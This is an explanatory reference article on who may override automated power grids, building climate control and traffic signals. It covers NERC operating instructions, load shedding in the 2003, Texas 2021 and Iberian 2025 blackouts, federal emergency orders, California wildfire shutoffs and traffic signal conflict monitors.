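# Human Override of Automated City Systems: Power Grids, Building Climate Control and Traffic Signals

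## What does it mean to override an automated city system?

Software controls much of a modern city's equipment. During a power shortage, a program may cut off some electricity customers to keep the rest supplied (load shedding). Other programs regulate the temperature in offices, schools and some homes, or time the traffic signals on main roads. An override is a human act that stops an automated controller, replaces its output, or forces it into another mode. Examples include an engineer putting a set of signals back on a fixed timetable and a tenant turning up the heating against a schedule. A train that trips the signals beside a level crossing does not count as an override, because one automatic device is interrupting another without a human decision. Traffic engineers call this preemption.

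The operator, meaning the organisation or duty staff that run a system from day to day, holds most of the power to override it. Mushkani (2025) argues in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* that residents should also have graded powers to pause urban control systems. Whether that is wise depends partly on how an override affects a running system.

### The control loop

A home thermostat shows the basic mechanism. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the resident picks a target, called the setpoint, such as 20°C. The controller compares the two and, if the room is too cold, sends a signal to an actuator, the part that does the physical work, which here is the boiler switch. The room warms, the sensor registers the change, and the comparison starts again. The simplest thermostats only switch the heat on and off, so the temperature drifts a little above and below the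 target. Better ones adjust the heat according to how far the room is from the target.

This is a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next decision. A boiler on a timer is an open loop because it runs for the same hour whatever the temperature of the house.

A control loop corrects only what its sensor measures. A thermostat in a warm hallway will hold the hallway at 20°C all night while the back bedroom stays at 14°C. The loop also doesn't check whether 20°C is a sensible target for the person living there. Someone can therefore come to harm even when every part works and the controller does exactly what its designers intended.

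### What the software runs, and how much of it learns

The main quantity measured on a power grid is frequency. All the generators in a region turn in step, which in North America means 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, describes several layers of control. Governors, which control the speed of individual generators much like a car's cruise control, raise output as frequency drops. Control-room software then calculates, at least every six seconds, how far its own area is out of balance and sends corrections to power stations.

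In NERC's example of the calculation, an area has contracted to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The area is generating 10 megawatts too little to meet its contract. It must also adjust its output by 50 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz that frequency deviates from 60, so at 60.01 hertz it should generate 5 megawatts less to help bring frequency down. The net result is that the area should generate 5 megawatts more than it does now.

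That is arithmetic and fixed rules. Machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, has so far had a mostly advisory role on the grid. In an analysis of SB 1011, a 2026 bill on utility automation, the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) wrote that the vast majority of utilities' automated systems are not generative AI, which does not rule out other kinds of machine learning. Its examples include the automatic recloser, a device that cuts power to a faulty line and restores it if the fault clears. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas load, lists two current uses of machine learning: a forecasting tool and a detector of unusual movements in market prices. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*,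 found utilities using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That would make it harder for anyone to decide whether to override the system.

The boundary is moving, though. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, and isolating a fault is much closer to action than forecasting is. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* covers 278 research projects that the U.S. Department of Energy announced in July 2026. Several are aimed at grid operations, but they are research awards, not systems in service.

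A large building's climate control includes many thermostat loops, fans, valves and a timetable. The timetable usually has a night setback, which lets the temperature drift once the building should be empty. None of this needs machine learning. A utility can also intervene through demand response, which reduces customers' electricity use at times of stress, often by controlling their devices remotely. RAND describes a newer AI product that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to hold temperatures more efficiently. In its researchers' model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. These modelled figures are little evidence of how comfortable occupants would be.

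Traffic signals traditionally run on fixed timings, an open loop like the boiler on its timer. Adaptive signal control closes the loop. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* (2025), it gathers traffic data in real time, assesses performance with an algorithm and adjusts the timing. The department's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, 36% of the state highway districts that run signals and 21% of the local agencies that do used adaptive control. Of those users, 86% of the districts and 55% of the local agencies had it at fewer than a quarter of their intersections. Adaptive control doesn't have to involve machine learning, since the algorithm can use a fixed formula, but some controllers in the research literature do learn by trial and error which timings score best.

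### Four kinds of override

People use the one word for acts that differ a great deal in what they leave running.

| Override | Power grid | Building | Traffic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the controller | Turn off automatic dispatch and direct power stations by hand | Switch off the heating controller | Set the signals to flash, or turn them off |
| Revert to a safe fallback state | Share power cuts by a fixed rota | Hold 20–24°C whenever people are inside | Run fixed timings with a walk phase every cycle |
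| Change the setpoint or priorities | Alter which lines a shedding program cuts first | Raise the target from 18°C to 21°C | Give more weight to people on foot |
| Exempt one household or site | Keep a clinic's line out of the rota | Release one flat from a remote temperature limit | Leave one crossing out of the adaptive scheme |

Stopping the controller requires the least understanding of any kind of override, but the controller's job then goes undone unless somebody does it by hand.

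A safe fallback state is a simpler mode to which a system returns when its normal controller stops. It differs from a plain stop because it has been tested in advance. In Mushkani's fallbacks, listed in the table, a building must stay warm and keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, and pedestrians must never face a red signal for longer than 60 seconds. On the grid, dispatch stops using machine learning and follows a fixed list of contingencies, so that the network can survive the loss of any single component. An operator who hasn't prepared these fallbacks beforehand can't improvise them during an emergency.

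Changing a setpoint leaves the automation running but gives it a different target. This is often the best remedy when the controller works well but its designers chose the wrong target. The person making the change needs to understand what the settings do, and raising the priority of one goal lowers that of another.

An exemption has the smallest reach, but in a shortage it shifts the burden to other customers. If a program has to shed 100 megawatts and the operator takes a 5-megawatt line off the list, other customers must give up those 5 megawatts. The exemption may well be right, for example if the line serves a hospital.

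### Ability, authority and duty

Override authority is the recognised right to override an automated system. It is distinct from the ability to do so, and a person can have either one without the other. A technician with the key to a signal cabinet can switch the traffic signals off, but might not have the authority to. A householder who owns a thermostat has every right to cool the bedroom, but may be unable to because a utility has locked the device remotely.

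Regulators, the public bodies with legal power over operators, do not control the systems directly. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, existing state law requires the utilities commission to set new rules when it finds, after a hearing, that a utility's practices are unsafe or unreasonable. The commission can order a utility to change how it sheds load, but it cannot itself switch a street's power back on during an outage.

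Someone with a duty to override must act when certain conditions hold and can be held responsible for failing to. This differs from a duty to make overriding possible. SB 1011, as introduced, would require every electricity or gas utility that uses an automated decision system to maintain a process by which qualified personnel can override or change its output. The bill would ensure that these staff can override the system, but it does not specify when they must do so or give residents any means of seeking an override.

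### How long there is to act

The power grid's response to losing a large generator is the clearest case of an automated system acting faster than people can. Frequency starts to fall at once. The momentum of the other spinning machines slows the fall over the first dozen seconds or so, and governors respond within milliseconds to seconds. If frequency drops to a set level, relays (automatic switches) disconnect preselected groups of customers within a few seconds or less. In NERC's example from the western grid, frequency reaches its lowest point about ten seconds after the generator trips.

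Ten seconds gives control-room dispatchers barely enough time to read an alarm. They step in later, in what NERC defines as the one-to-ten-minute range, and work with software to bring frequency back to normal. From ten minutes to several hours, they arrange reserves for the next failure.

People therefore can't sensibly have a right to approve each relay's action, because the grid would be in trouble before they had understood the question. They have to control the fastest devices either beforehand, by choosing which lines a relay cuts and at what grid frequency, or afterward, by deciding how quickly the affected customers get their power back. A resident can reasonably object to the choice of line, but the time to do so is months before a shortage.

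Traffic signals and buildings change more slowly than power grids. A signal cycle takes a minute or two, so a traffic engineer watching a screen can step in between cycles. A heavy building takes hours to warm or cool, which gives a caretaker or a cold occupant time to notice and act.

Regulators are slower still, since a hearing needs notice, evidence and argument. SB 1011, for example, provides for 180 days' notice to trade unions before a utility introduces a system that affects their members' work, and 18 months of supervised trial before the system goes live. A public body working at that pace can change the rules for the following summer but can't respond to a blackout in progress.

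### Sudden danger and slow harm

During a heatwave in 2022, Xcel Energy raised the setpoint on some Colorado customers' air conditioning and locked it there. A lockout like this may endanger someone old or ill within hours. The danger is easy to recognize from a thermometer reading and from how unwell the person feels. The person in the room is best placed to respond, and above all needs to be able to override the locked setting.

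At a crossing near a home for older people, an adaptive controller might aim to move as many vehicles as possible. Each wait to cross is only a nuisance, and no engineer would stop the controller over one of them. But the harm builds up over months for people who walk slowly and may start going out less. The evidence for this harm is thin. In Mushkani's simulation of a small street grid, pedestrians waited a median of about 90 seconds under the ordinary adaptive controller, but the streets and traffic were synthetic.

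The third case is a district that keeps losing its power. One outage can be bad luck, and a program that picked the district once may have had a sound reason, but repeated outages there are a distributional harm, meaning one that falls more heavily on one group of residents than on others. Mushkani cites studies which found that outages and slow restoration affect poorer communities more. At least one of them concerns outages from severe weather, so it doesn't show that load-shedding software picks poor districts. RAND raises a related risk for AI on the grid: the system's objective might not prevent it from diverting energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved overall performance.

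Residents of a single district can't easily detect a pattern of this sort. If a city had ten districts of equal size and ten rotating power cuts in a summer, each hitting one district at random, any given district would have only about a 1.3% chance of being cut four or more times. But in roughly one summer out of eight, at least one district would be. Its residents would feel singled out and would have good reason to ask for the operator's records, but four cuts would not prove that the choice wasn't random. Settling the question requires data on every district over a longer period, which residents rarely have, and acting on the answer requires someone with authority over problems that extend beyond a single emergency.

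### When switching off does the damage

Switching off automatic controls can be dangerous on a power grid, although switching off a machine tool is usually the cautious choice. NERC explains that if a generator were lost and governors did not act, frequency would keep falling until demand had dropped to match the remaining supply. Demand would drop partly because motors turn more slowly and use less power as frequency falls. Supply and demand might balance only at a very low frequency, and the likely results include cascading outages or a complete collapse. Someone who disabled the governors out of distrust for automation would expose every customer to those risks.

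Requiring a person to approve each action an automated system takes can have much the same effect as switching it off. As introduced, SB 1011 would forbid utilities from using high-risk automated systems unless a person approves the outcome. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications warned that this could stop utilities from using automatic reclosers or the valves that shut off gas during an earthquake. These devices prevent fires and injuries because they act without waiting for human approval.

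Switching off one part of a network may also disturb the rest. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid and found that overall performance began to decline as more of its operators gained AI. Operators without it struggled to interpret the others' unexpected actions. The simulations suggest that a mixture of AI and older control can perform worse than either alone. An override in one control room creates such a mixture, although the simulations did not test turning an operator's AI off partway through.

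In a building, a stop that shuts off the heating may also shut off the ventilation, which is why Mushkani's fallback includes a carbon dioxide limit. Fallbacks also have drawbacks. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that adaptive signals can react to crashes, roadworks and special events, which traditional timed signals cannot. An engineer who reverts to fixed timings to help pedestrians loses that ability, and some of those same pedestrians may be worse off on the evening of a big football match, when the fixed timings don't allow for the crowd.

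## Who can take control of the power grid, and on what grounds?

A chain of control rooms has authority over the North American grid, with automatic relays beneath them and the federal government above. Staff in one room can give binding orders to the next room down. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, makes NERC's standards mandatory. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved the operating standards that control rooms still follow in revised form. Residents are not part of the chain. They usually have a small say, either beforehand, when planners decide which lines to cut, or afterward, when a regulator reviews what happened. The automation is conventional control, except for some of the forecasting behind California's wildfire shutoffs.

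### The relays at the bottom

The relays that cut customers off when frequency falls are the grid's last resort, and people control them by designing how they respond. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires a planning coordinator, the body that studies a region's grid years ahead, to produce a program that can handle a shortfall of up to 25% in simulation. The shortfall is the gap between demand and generation, divided by demand. If customers want 10,000 megawatts and power stations can supply only 7,500, the shortfall is 25%, and the relays must disconnect enough customers to close most of the gap. Frequency must then stay within set limits for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz.

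The coordinator must repeat this assessment at least every five years. If part of the grid separates from the rest and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays, the coordinator must review the relays' performance within a year. If the design proved deficient, the coordinator must reassess it within two years of the event.

These tests cover only whether the grid survives, not who lives on the lines that the relays cut. Before finalising the program, the coordinator must answer written comments from the companies that own the relays and the transmission equipment, and say whether it will make changes. It doesn't have to answer residents, even though an objection at this stage could still change the choice of lines.

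### Who may give a binding instruction

The local control room is the next level of control above the relays. It usually belongs to a distribution provider, the utility that runs the lines into homes, and its dispatchers can black out a neighbourhood by opening a switch. They take orders from a transmission operator, which looks after the high-voltage lines in its area, and a balancing authority, which keeps supply and demand matched. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can direct all of them.

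The binding order is called an operating instruction, which NERC's glossary defines as a command from staff responsible for running the grid in real time to change or preserve the state of a piece of equipment. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to keep their areas reliable, by their own actions or by issuing these instructions. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) puts the same obligation on reliability coordinators. All three therefore have a duty to override as well as the authority, and they break the rules if they do nothing while their area fails.

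A recipient may refuse an instruction only if it is physically impossible to carry out or would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. Anyone who can't comply must tell whoever gave the instruction, and an organisation that refuses because of such a requirement must be able to show auditors a copy of it.

Suppose a transmission operator tells a utility to drop 50 megawatts, and the next line on the rota feeds a district that has already lost power twice that week. The utility's dispatcher may be free to pick another line. But she can refuse to make the cut on the grounds that it is unfair or will harm residents, for example by leaving them cold, only to the extent that a regulator or legislature has already written those grounds into a rule.

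Reliability coordinators may also disagree about whether there is an emergency. NERC's *IRO-014-3* then requires the others to carry out the plan of the coordinator that identified the emergency, unless doing so would violate the same kinds of requirement. This favours acting on a false alarm over delaying in a real emergency. That is probably right for a network on which a failure can spread in minutes, though customers may lose power because of a false alarm.

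The control rooms must keep evidence of all this, such as logs and voice recordings, for compliance auditors. For instructions from a reliability coordinator, the standard retention period is 90 days for recordings and 12 months for documents, or longer during an investigation. A resident who begins to suspect a pattern six months after a string of outages may therefore find that the recordings no longer exist.

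### What counts as an emergency

NERC's glossary defines an emergency as any abnormal condition that requires automatic or immediate manual action to prevent or limit transmission or generation failures that could harm the reliability of the wider grid. Because this definition concerns the network, a district without heat in January is not an emergency if the rest of the system is stable.

When supply runs short, the reliability coordinator declares one of three alert levels set out in the emergency operations standard, EOP-011. At level 1, the balancing authority is using all its available generation and is concerned about its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer meet its expected needs and turns to public appeals and demand response, including remote control of thermostats. At level 3, it is cutting off, or is about to cut off, customers who never agreed to an interruption. Residents'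 only formal role in this process is to use less electricity when asked.

Operators can also give orders outside emergencies. An earlier version of the rules distinguished special reliability directives from ordinary instructions. FERC objected that directives should be "mandatory at all times, and not just during emergencies", and NERC dropped the distinction, reasoning that an order to leave a line in service can matter as much in normal conditions as in a crisis. Transmission operators must also make sure someone assesses the state of their system at least every 30 minutes, so in principle they should see many emergencies coming.

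### The order nobody gave in 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron. Its alarm software had failed shortly after 2 p.m., and its operators did not know. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off automatically, which shifted their load to the remaining lines. At 4:06 p.m. the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the region.

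The task force estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout, which interrupted about 61,800 megawatts. The cut would have been about 2.4% of that loss. The customers cut off would have lost power on a hot afternoon without knowing that this had prevented a larger blackout.

Neither FirstEnergy nor its reliability coordinator, MISO, gave the order. They had more than 20 minutes after the third line failed, far longer than the few seconds in which relays act. But FirstEnergy's staff didn't understand how bad things were, and MISO's monitoring software was not working for most of the afternoon. It is also doubtful that FirstEnergy could have cut that much load quickly. NERC later required the company to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts in the area within ten minutes of an instruction, which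 suggests that this capability needed improvement.

The task force also recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and say publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure. FirstEnergy's dispatchers did not know they had a decision to make, so fear of being sued was not what stopped them. But the recommendation addresses a real problem, because a dispatcher who blacks out part of Cleveland causes visible harm and, if the decision works, has no regional blackout to point to in its defence.

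Legal protection can also go much further than this. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has sovereign immunity, a state's protection from lawsuits. The ruling blocked claims over the February 2021 blackouts without a trial of ERCOT's conduct. Under the task force's version, a court could still examine whether an operator followed the guidelines, but sovereign immunity leaves that question to regulators and politicians.

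### Choosing who loses power

In an order to shed load, the transmission operator or balancing authority normally sets the amount, and the local utility chooses which lines to disconnect. The utility cannot easily choose individual customers, because the switches it controls remotely usually cut off a whole feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood. A house on the same feeder as a hospital therefore shares the hospital's protection, while a house two streets away on another feeder can lose power.

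Operators usually rotate the cuts so that nobody goes without power for long. *When manual load shedding is necessary*, from MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, describes rotation as the general practice in widespread shortages. It warns that extreme events may force operators to cut large amounts of power quickly while still protecting hospitals and first responders.

A hypothetical utility shows why those two demands conflict. Its customers use 1,000 megawatts, of which 350 are on feeders that serve hospitals, waterworks and similar users. Another 250 megawatts are on feeders with relays that disconnect them automatically if frequency suddenly drops. The utility wants to leave those feeders connected, because a relay can't reduce demand on a feeder that is already off. That leaves 400 megawatts to rotate. If the utility is ordered to cut 100 megawatts, each of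 the remaining feeders is off a quarter of the time, but if the order is for 400, they are all off all the time and rotation ends. Customers on these feeders bear the whole shortage, and each feeder the utility adds to the protected list reduces the amount it can cut before rotation ends.

Something close to this happened in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm froze power stations and gas supplies while demand for heating rose sharply. ERCOT ordered utilities to shed as much as 20,000 megawatts. Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*, from the state's reliability monitor, calls it the largest controlled load shed in U.S. history. According to the joint inquiry by FERC and NERC staff, frequency had been below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes generators could have begun disconnecting to avoid damage. ERCOT's dispatchers had the authority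 to order the cuts, and by using it they very likely kept the whole Texas grid from collapsing. But many utilities could not rotate cuts of that size, and some homes went without power for days. The state's health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

In *Frozen Out in Texas*, Carvallo and colleagues (2021) used satellite images of night-time lights to see where the outages occurred. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to suffer a blackout as predominantly white areas. The images don't show whether a utility switched off a feeder or ice brought it down, or why a utility chose a particular feeder. If hospitals, police stations and other protected sites are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others, a rule to spare their feeders would produce such a gap without anyone intending it. The finding is good evidence that the harm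 was unevenly distributed, but weak evidence about the cause. Establishing the cause would require comparing the utilities' switching records and protected lists with the census.

The blackouts also made the shortage worse. Utilities cut some feeders that supplied gas wells, processing plants and compressors, and gas-fired power stations then ran short of fuel. In its 2024 *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5*, FERC wrote that protecting the gas facilities that supply generators was essential to reliable operation. The joint inquiry had found that gas supply problems were the second largest cause of the lost generation. Under the revised emergency standard, transmission operators must consider how load shedding would affect critical gas facilities and limit the overlap between the feeders they cut manually and those that relays cut automatically.

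Beyond that, protection is largely a local choice. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* advises utilities but is not mandatory. The commission expects each utility to set its own classes of critical load and order of priority, guided by public safety and wellbeing. Local discretion makes sense because networks differ so much, but two similar clinics a few miles apart may have different protection as a result. Texans who depend on electrical medical equipment can register with their utility, with a doctor's support. Registration gives them extra notice in some situations but does not guarantee power, so they still need a battery or somewhere else to go.

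Texas has since made it easier to cut power to large customers, chiefly data centres. Senate Bill 6 (2025) requires sites that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect after 2025 to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected when the grid is shedding load. Critical gas facilities and some other essential sites are exempt. Disconnecting data centres reduces the amount of power that utilities must cut from households. Federal rules may follow, as Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News* reports that FERC directed NERC in July 2026 to write standards for the risks that computational loads pose to the grid.

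### Emergency orders from Washington

The Secretary of Energy has the highest override authority in the United States. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the secretary to order power companies to generate, deliver or exchange electricity, or to make temporary connections, in wartime or in an emergency. The emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". This definition is much looser than NERC's, which requires a condition that calls for immediate action. An order that may conflict with an environmental rule lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. The statute protects a company from liability if it breaks the environmental rule to comply with the order.

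Some uses in 2025 and 2026 were traditional responses to a short crisis. During a heatwave in June 2025, the Department of Energy allowed Duke Energy to run power stations beyond their pollution limits. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorised ERCOT and other grid operators to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites.

The department issued other orders over a longer-term problem, arguing that demand was rising while too many power stations retired. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to keep running, and it later renewed the order into 2026. It issued similar orders for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania and, at the end of 2025, for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. The chair of Michigan's utilities commission responded that neither the state nor its region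 faced an energy emergency, and the state's attorney general and several environmental groups challenged the Campbell order in court.

The dispute is over what "emergency" means. If it includes a raised risk of shortage over the next few years, the secretary can overrule, for 90 days at a time, a plant retirement that a utility and its state regulator spent years planning. If it covers only a shortage that is happening or close, the power is much narrower. The department's worry has some merit, since nobody can rebuild a demolished power station during a heatwave. But the case for emergency powers is that there is no time for hearings and evidence, and a risk that persists for years leaves time for both.

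These orders change which power stations automated controllers can use, but seldom stop the controllers themselves. Campbell's owner reported tens of millions of dollars in net costs, which FERC allowed it to recover from customers across much of the Midwest. A resident affected by an order has 30 days to ask the department for a rehearing and can then go to a federal appeals court. In practice, states and well-funded groups bring these challenges, and a 90-day order may expire before a court rules on it.

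### Cutting power on a forecast

California's utilities turn off power lines before any fault occurs, because a line that falls in a dry windstorm can start a fire. The state calls this a public safety power shutoff. The grounds differ from those for load shedding because the grid itself is usually in no danger.

PG&E, the largest of these utilities, looks for a combination of humidity below about 30%, sustained winds of around 20 miles an hour with stronger gusts, dry vegetation, and a National Weather Service fire warning. It also uses machine-learning models, trained on past weather and outages, to estimate where the wind is likely to break equipment and start a fire. A company executive considers these estimates and decides whether to shut off the power. The state's utilities commission requires the utility to use shutoffs only as a last resort and expects it to weigh the danger of fire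 against the harm of the outage.

A utility must try to warn emergency services and other critical organisations two to three days before shutting off power, and all affected customers one to two days before. It must notify them again in the last few hours before the shutoff, when the power goes off, and when it comes back. Where it can, it must restore power within 24 hours after the dangerous weather ends. It files a report on the event within ten business days, and the public may comment on it.

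Residents cannot veto or postpone these shutoffs, but they have much more protection than when relays or dispatchers cut them off. They get notice and a published explanation, and the regulator has punished failures. In October 2019 PG&E cut off more than 700,000 customer accounts in a single event, and its website crashed because so many people were looking for information. The commission later penalised the company $106 million for that autumn's shutoffs, although bill credits already given to customers covered $86 million of it. Among other failures, it found that PG&E had given no warning to about 50,000 customers, some 1,100 of whom had registered a medical need for power.

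It is hard to tell afterwards whether a shutoff was justified. Crews inspect the lines before switching them back on, and a branch across a wire is some evidence that a fire might have started, but it doesn't show how far the fire would have spread. Mistakenly leaving a line on is easier to recognize. In October 2019 PG&E turned off local lines in part of Sonoma County but left a high-voltage transmission line on, because the forecast had not met its criteria for that kind of line. State investigators found that the transmission line started the Kincade Fire. Outcomes like this push a utility towards more shutoffs, particularly when it may have to pay for a fire and customers bear most of the cost of an outage. In 2021 the commission tried to counter this incentive by barring utilities from recovering revenue lost during shutoffs until they improved how they carried out shutoffs.

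### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

All these powers depend on an operator being able to do something useful in the time available. On 28 April 2025, Spain's grid operators could not, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the outage affected nearly 60 million people and lasted about 17 hours in the last places to recover.

The problem was voltage, roughly the electrical pressure in the lines. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between equipment and does no useful work. Too much reactive power in an area raises the voltage. Generators can absorb some of it, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when needed. Lines that carry little power tend to add to the excess. When voltage rises too high, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and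 losing any that were absorbing reactive power raises the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by the association of European transmission operators, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
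| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The last event came 24 seconds after the first and only five seconds after the losses in Badajoz. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because it corrects a shortage of generation and this collapse began with excess voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise voltage.

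Spanish and French operators had already intervened around midday, when power began to oscillate between regions. They followed an agreed protocol and damped the swings, but their measures also raised voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Voltage had at times been low during the swings, so staff had disconnected some of the shunt reactors, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and Power Magazine reported that they didn't have enough time to decide on and carry out the reconnection. According to pv magazine, operators also lacked a live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. An operator with full authority to connect a reactor might therefore not have known in time that it was needed.

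Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its reactors had operated correctly and that the fault lay with generators that had failed to absorb reactive power as the rules required. The expert panel did find that some conventional generators had diverged from the requirements, but it also found that the requirements did not specify how fast generators should respond and set no financial penalty for missing the target. Many renewable plants ran in a fixed mode that did not react to voltage. The two accounts of the reactors are compatible, because reactors can work perfectly once connected and still be no use if nobody can connect them in time. The panel's account of who was responsible is stronger, since experts from two unaffected operators led the panel and regulators sat on it, whereas Red Eléctrica was judging its own conduct.

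The panel recommended changing voltage control and the automatic defence plans so that they can handle rapid voltage changes. A faster chain of command would have made little difference in those last seconds.

That review's panel did not include residents either. Its 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records two workshops for stakeholder committees during the investigation, and the final report leaves liability to the national authorities.

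## Who can take control of traffic signals?

Traffic engineers who work for a city, county or state have most of the authority to override traffic signals in the United States. Police officers and fire crews can take over an intersection for a few minutes at a time. Residents can ask for a change, but an engineer decides. They all have far more time to act than Spain's grid operators had, except when a fault gives two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once. That could cause a crash before anyone could react, so signal cabinets contain a separate device to detect the fault.

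### Inside the cabinet

At a conventional traffic signal, a metal cabinet beside the intersection holds the controller, a small computer that determines which lights should be on. The controller sends commands to load switches, which turn the current to each light on and off. A separate device, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage on the wires to the lights, so it checks the switches' actual output and not just the controller's commands.

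According to Eberle Design Inc.'s *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit Operations Manual*, the monitor detects conflicting go signals and sets of signals with no voltage. If a load switch sticks and the north-south green stays lit, the controller still moves on to the east-west green. The monitor detects two greens that should never appear together and, in under a second, disconnects the controller from the lights and sets the whole intersection flashing. Jefferson County, Colorado, explains to residents in *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021) that the signals keep flashing until a technician can fix the fault.

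Every light should flash red after a malfunction, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Flashing Operation*. Drivers must treat a flashing red as a stop sign, so the intersection becomes a slow but fairly safe four-way stop. During maintenance, technicians may instead set the signals to flash yellow on a busy main street and red on the side street. Drivers may pass a flashing yellow cautiously without stopping, according to Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, so the main street becomes harder to cross on foot.

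The conflict monitor does not trip when a signal head is twisted so that the wrong drivers can see it, because the voltages remain normal. Jefferson County notes that strong winds or accidents sometimes cause this. The monitor can also fail, and Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015) recommends testing each unit at least once a year.

The conflict monitor's independence matters most when somebody misuses the controller. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) describes an experiment on a network of 100 American traffic lights, in which researchers showed that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. An attacker who tried to turn all the lights green would also have to defeat the conflict monitor. If the monitor still worked, the intersection would probably get stuck on flashing red, which is a nuisance but much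 less dangerous.

### What adaptive control may change

Adaptive signal control adjusts three main quantities. The cycle length is the time the signals take to complete one full sequence. The split is each approach's share of the cycle, for example 50 seconds for the main road and 40 for the side road. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one intersection and at the next. If two intersections are 880 feet apart and traffic moves at 30 miles an hour, an offset of 20 seconds lets a group of cars reach the second one as it turns green.

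Engineers set limits that the adaptive software may not cross. A minimum green gives the first drivers time to react and move off. Pedestrian clearance, usually the flashing hand or countdown, gives people time to finish crossing. The yellow may not vary from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan. *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023), from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), quotes this rule from the 2009 edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the national standard for signs and signals. The period when all directions are red may not shrink either, but the controller may extend it if a detector predicts that a driver is about to run the light.

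These limits protect people who move at the assumed speed. Engineers usually calculate pedestrian clearance for someone walking 3.5 feet per second, which gives 16 seconds to cross a road 56 feet wide. A person who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs more than 22 seconds. If she steps off the curb just as the walk signal ends, she will still be in the road six seconds after the countdown finishes, even though the software has stayed within every limit. The limits also do not directly cap how long she waits to start crossing, which is the harm in Mushkani's simulation.

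When a detector fails, the controller is usually programmed to treat that approach as if a vehicle were always waiting and give it a green in every cycle. This wastes some time, but treating the approach as empty could leave a driver at a red light indefinitely. When the link to the central computer fails, the local controller typically reverts to a stored timetable and its own clock. SCATS, an adaptive system developed in Sydney, has fallbacks of this kind. How well they work depends on the age of the timetable. If engineers last updated it ten years ago, the signals will be timed for the traffic of that period, and nobody can adjust them from the centre until the link is restored.

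An engineer who overrides an adaptive system may also lose its benefits. Mirjalili reports that a pilot of Surtrac, the adaptive system in Pittsburgh, cut travel time by 25%, waiting by 40% and estimated emissions by more than 20%. These figures come from timed drives through nine intersections under the old and new timings, so they don't show whether pedestrians waited longer. Surtrac uses a scheduling algorithm that plans ahead from measured traffic. It is AI in a broad sense, but it doesn't learn its timings by trial and error.

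### Police officers and traffic-centre staff

Many signal cabinets have a small locked door for the police, with switches behind it that set the signals to flash or turn them off, and often a socket for a hand-held button. An officer at a stadium can press the button to end one green and start the next when the crowd has cleared. The controller still times the yellow and all-red periods, so the officer can't make the lights change unsafely fast.

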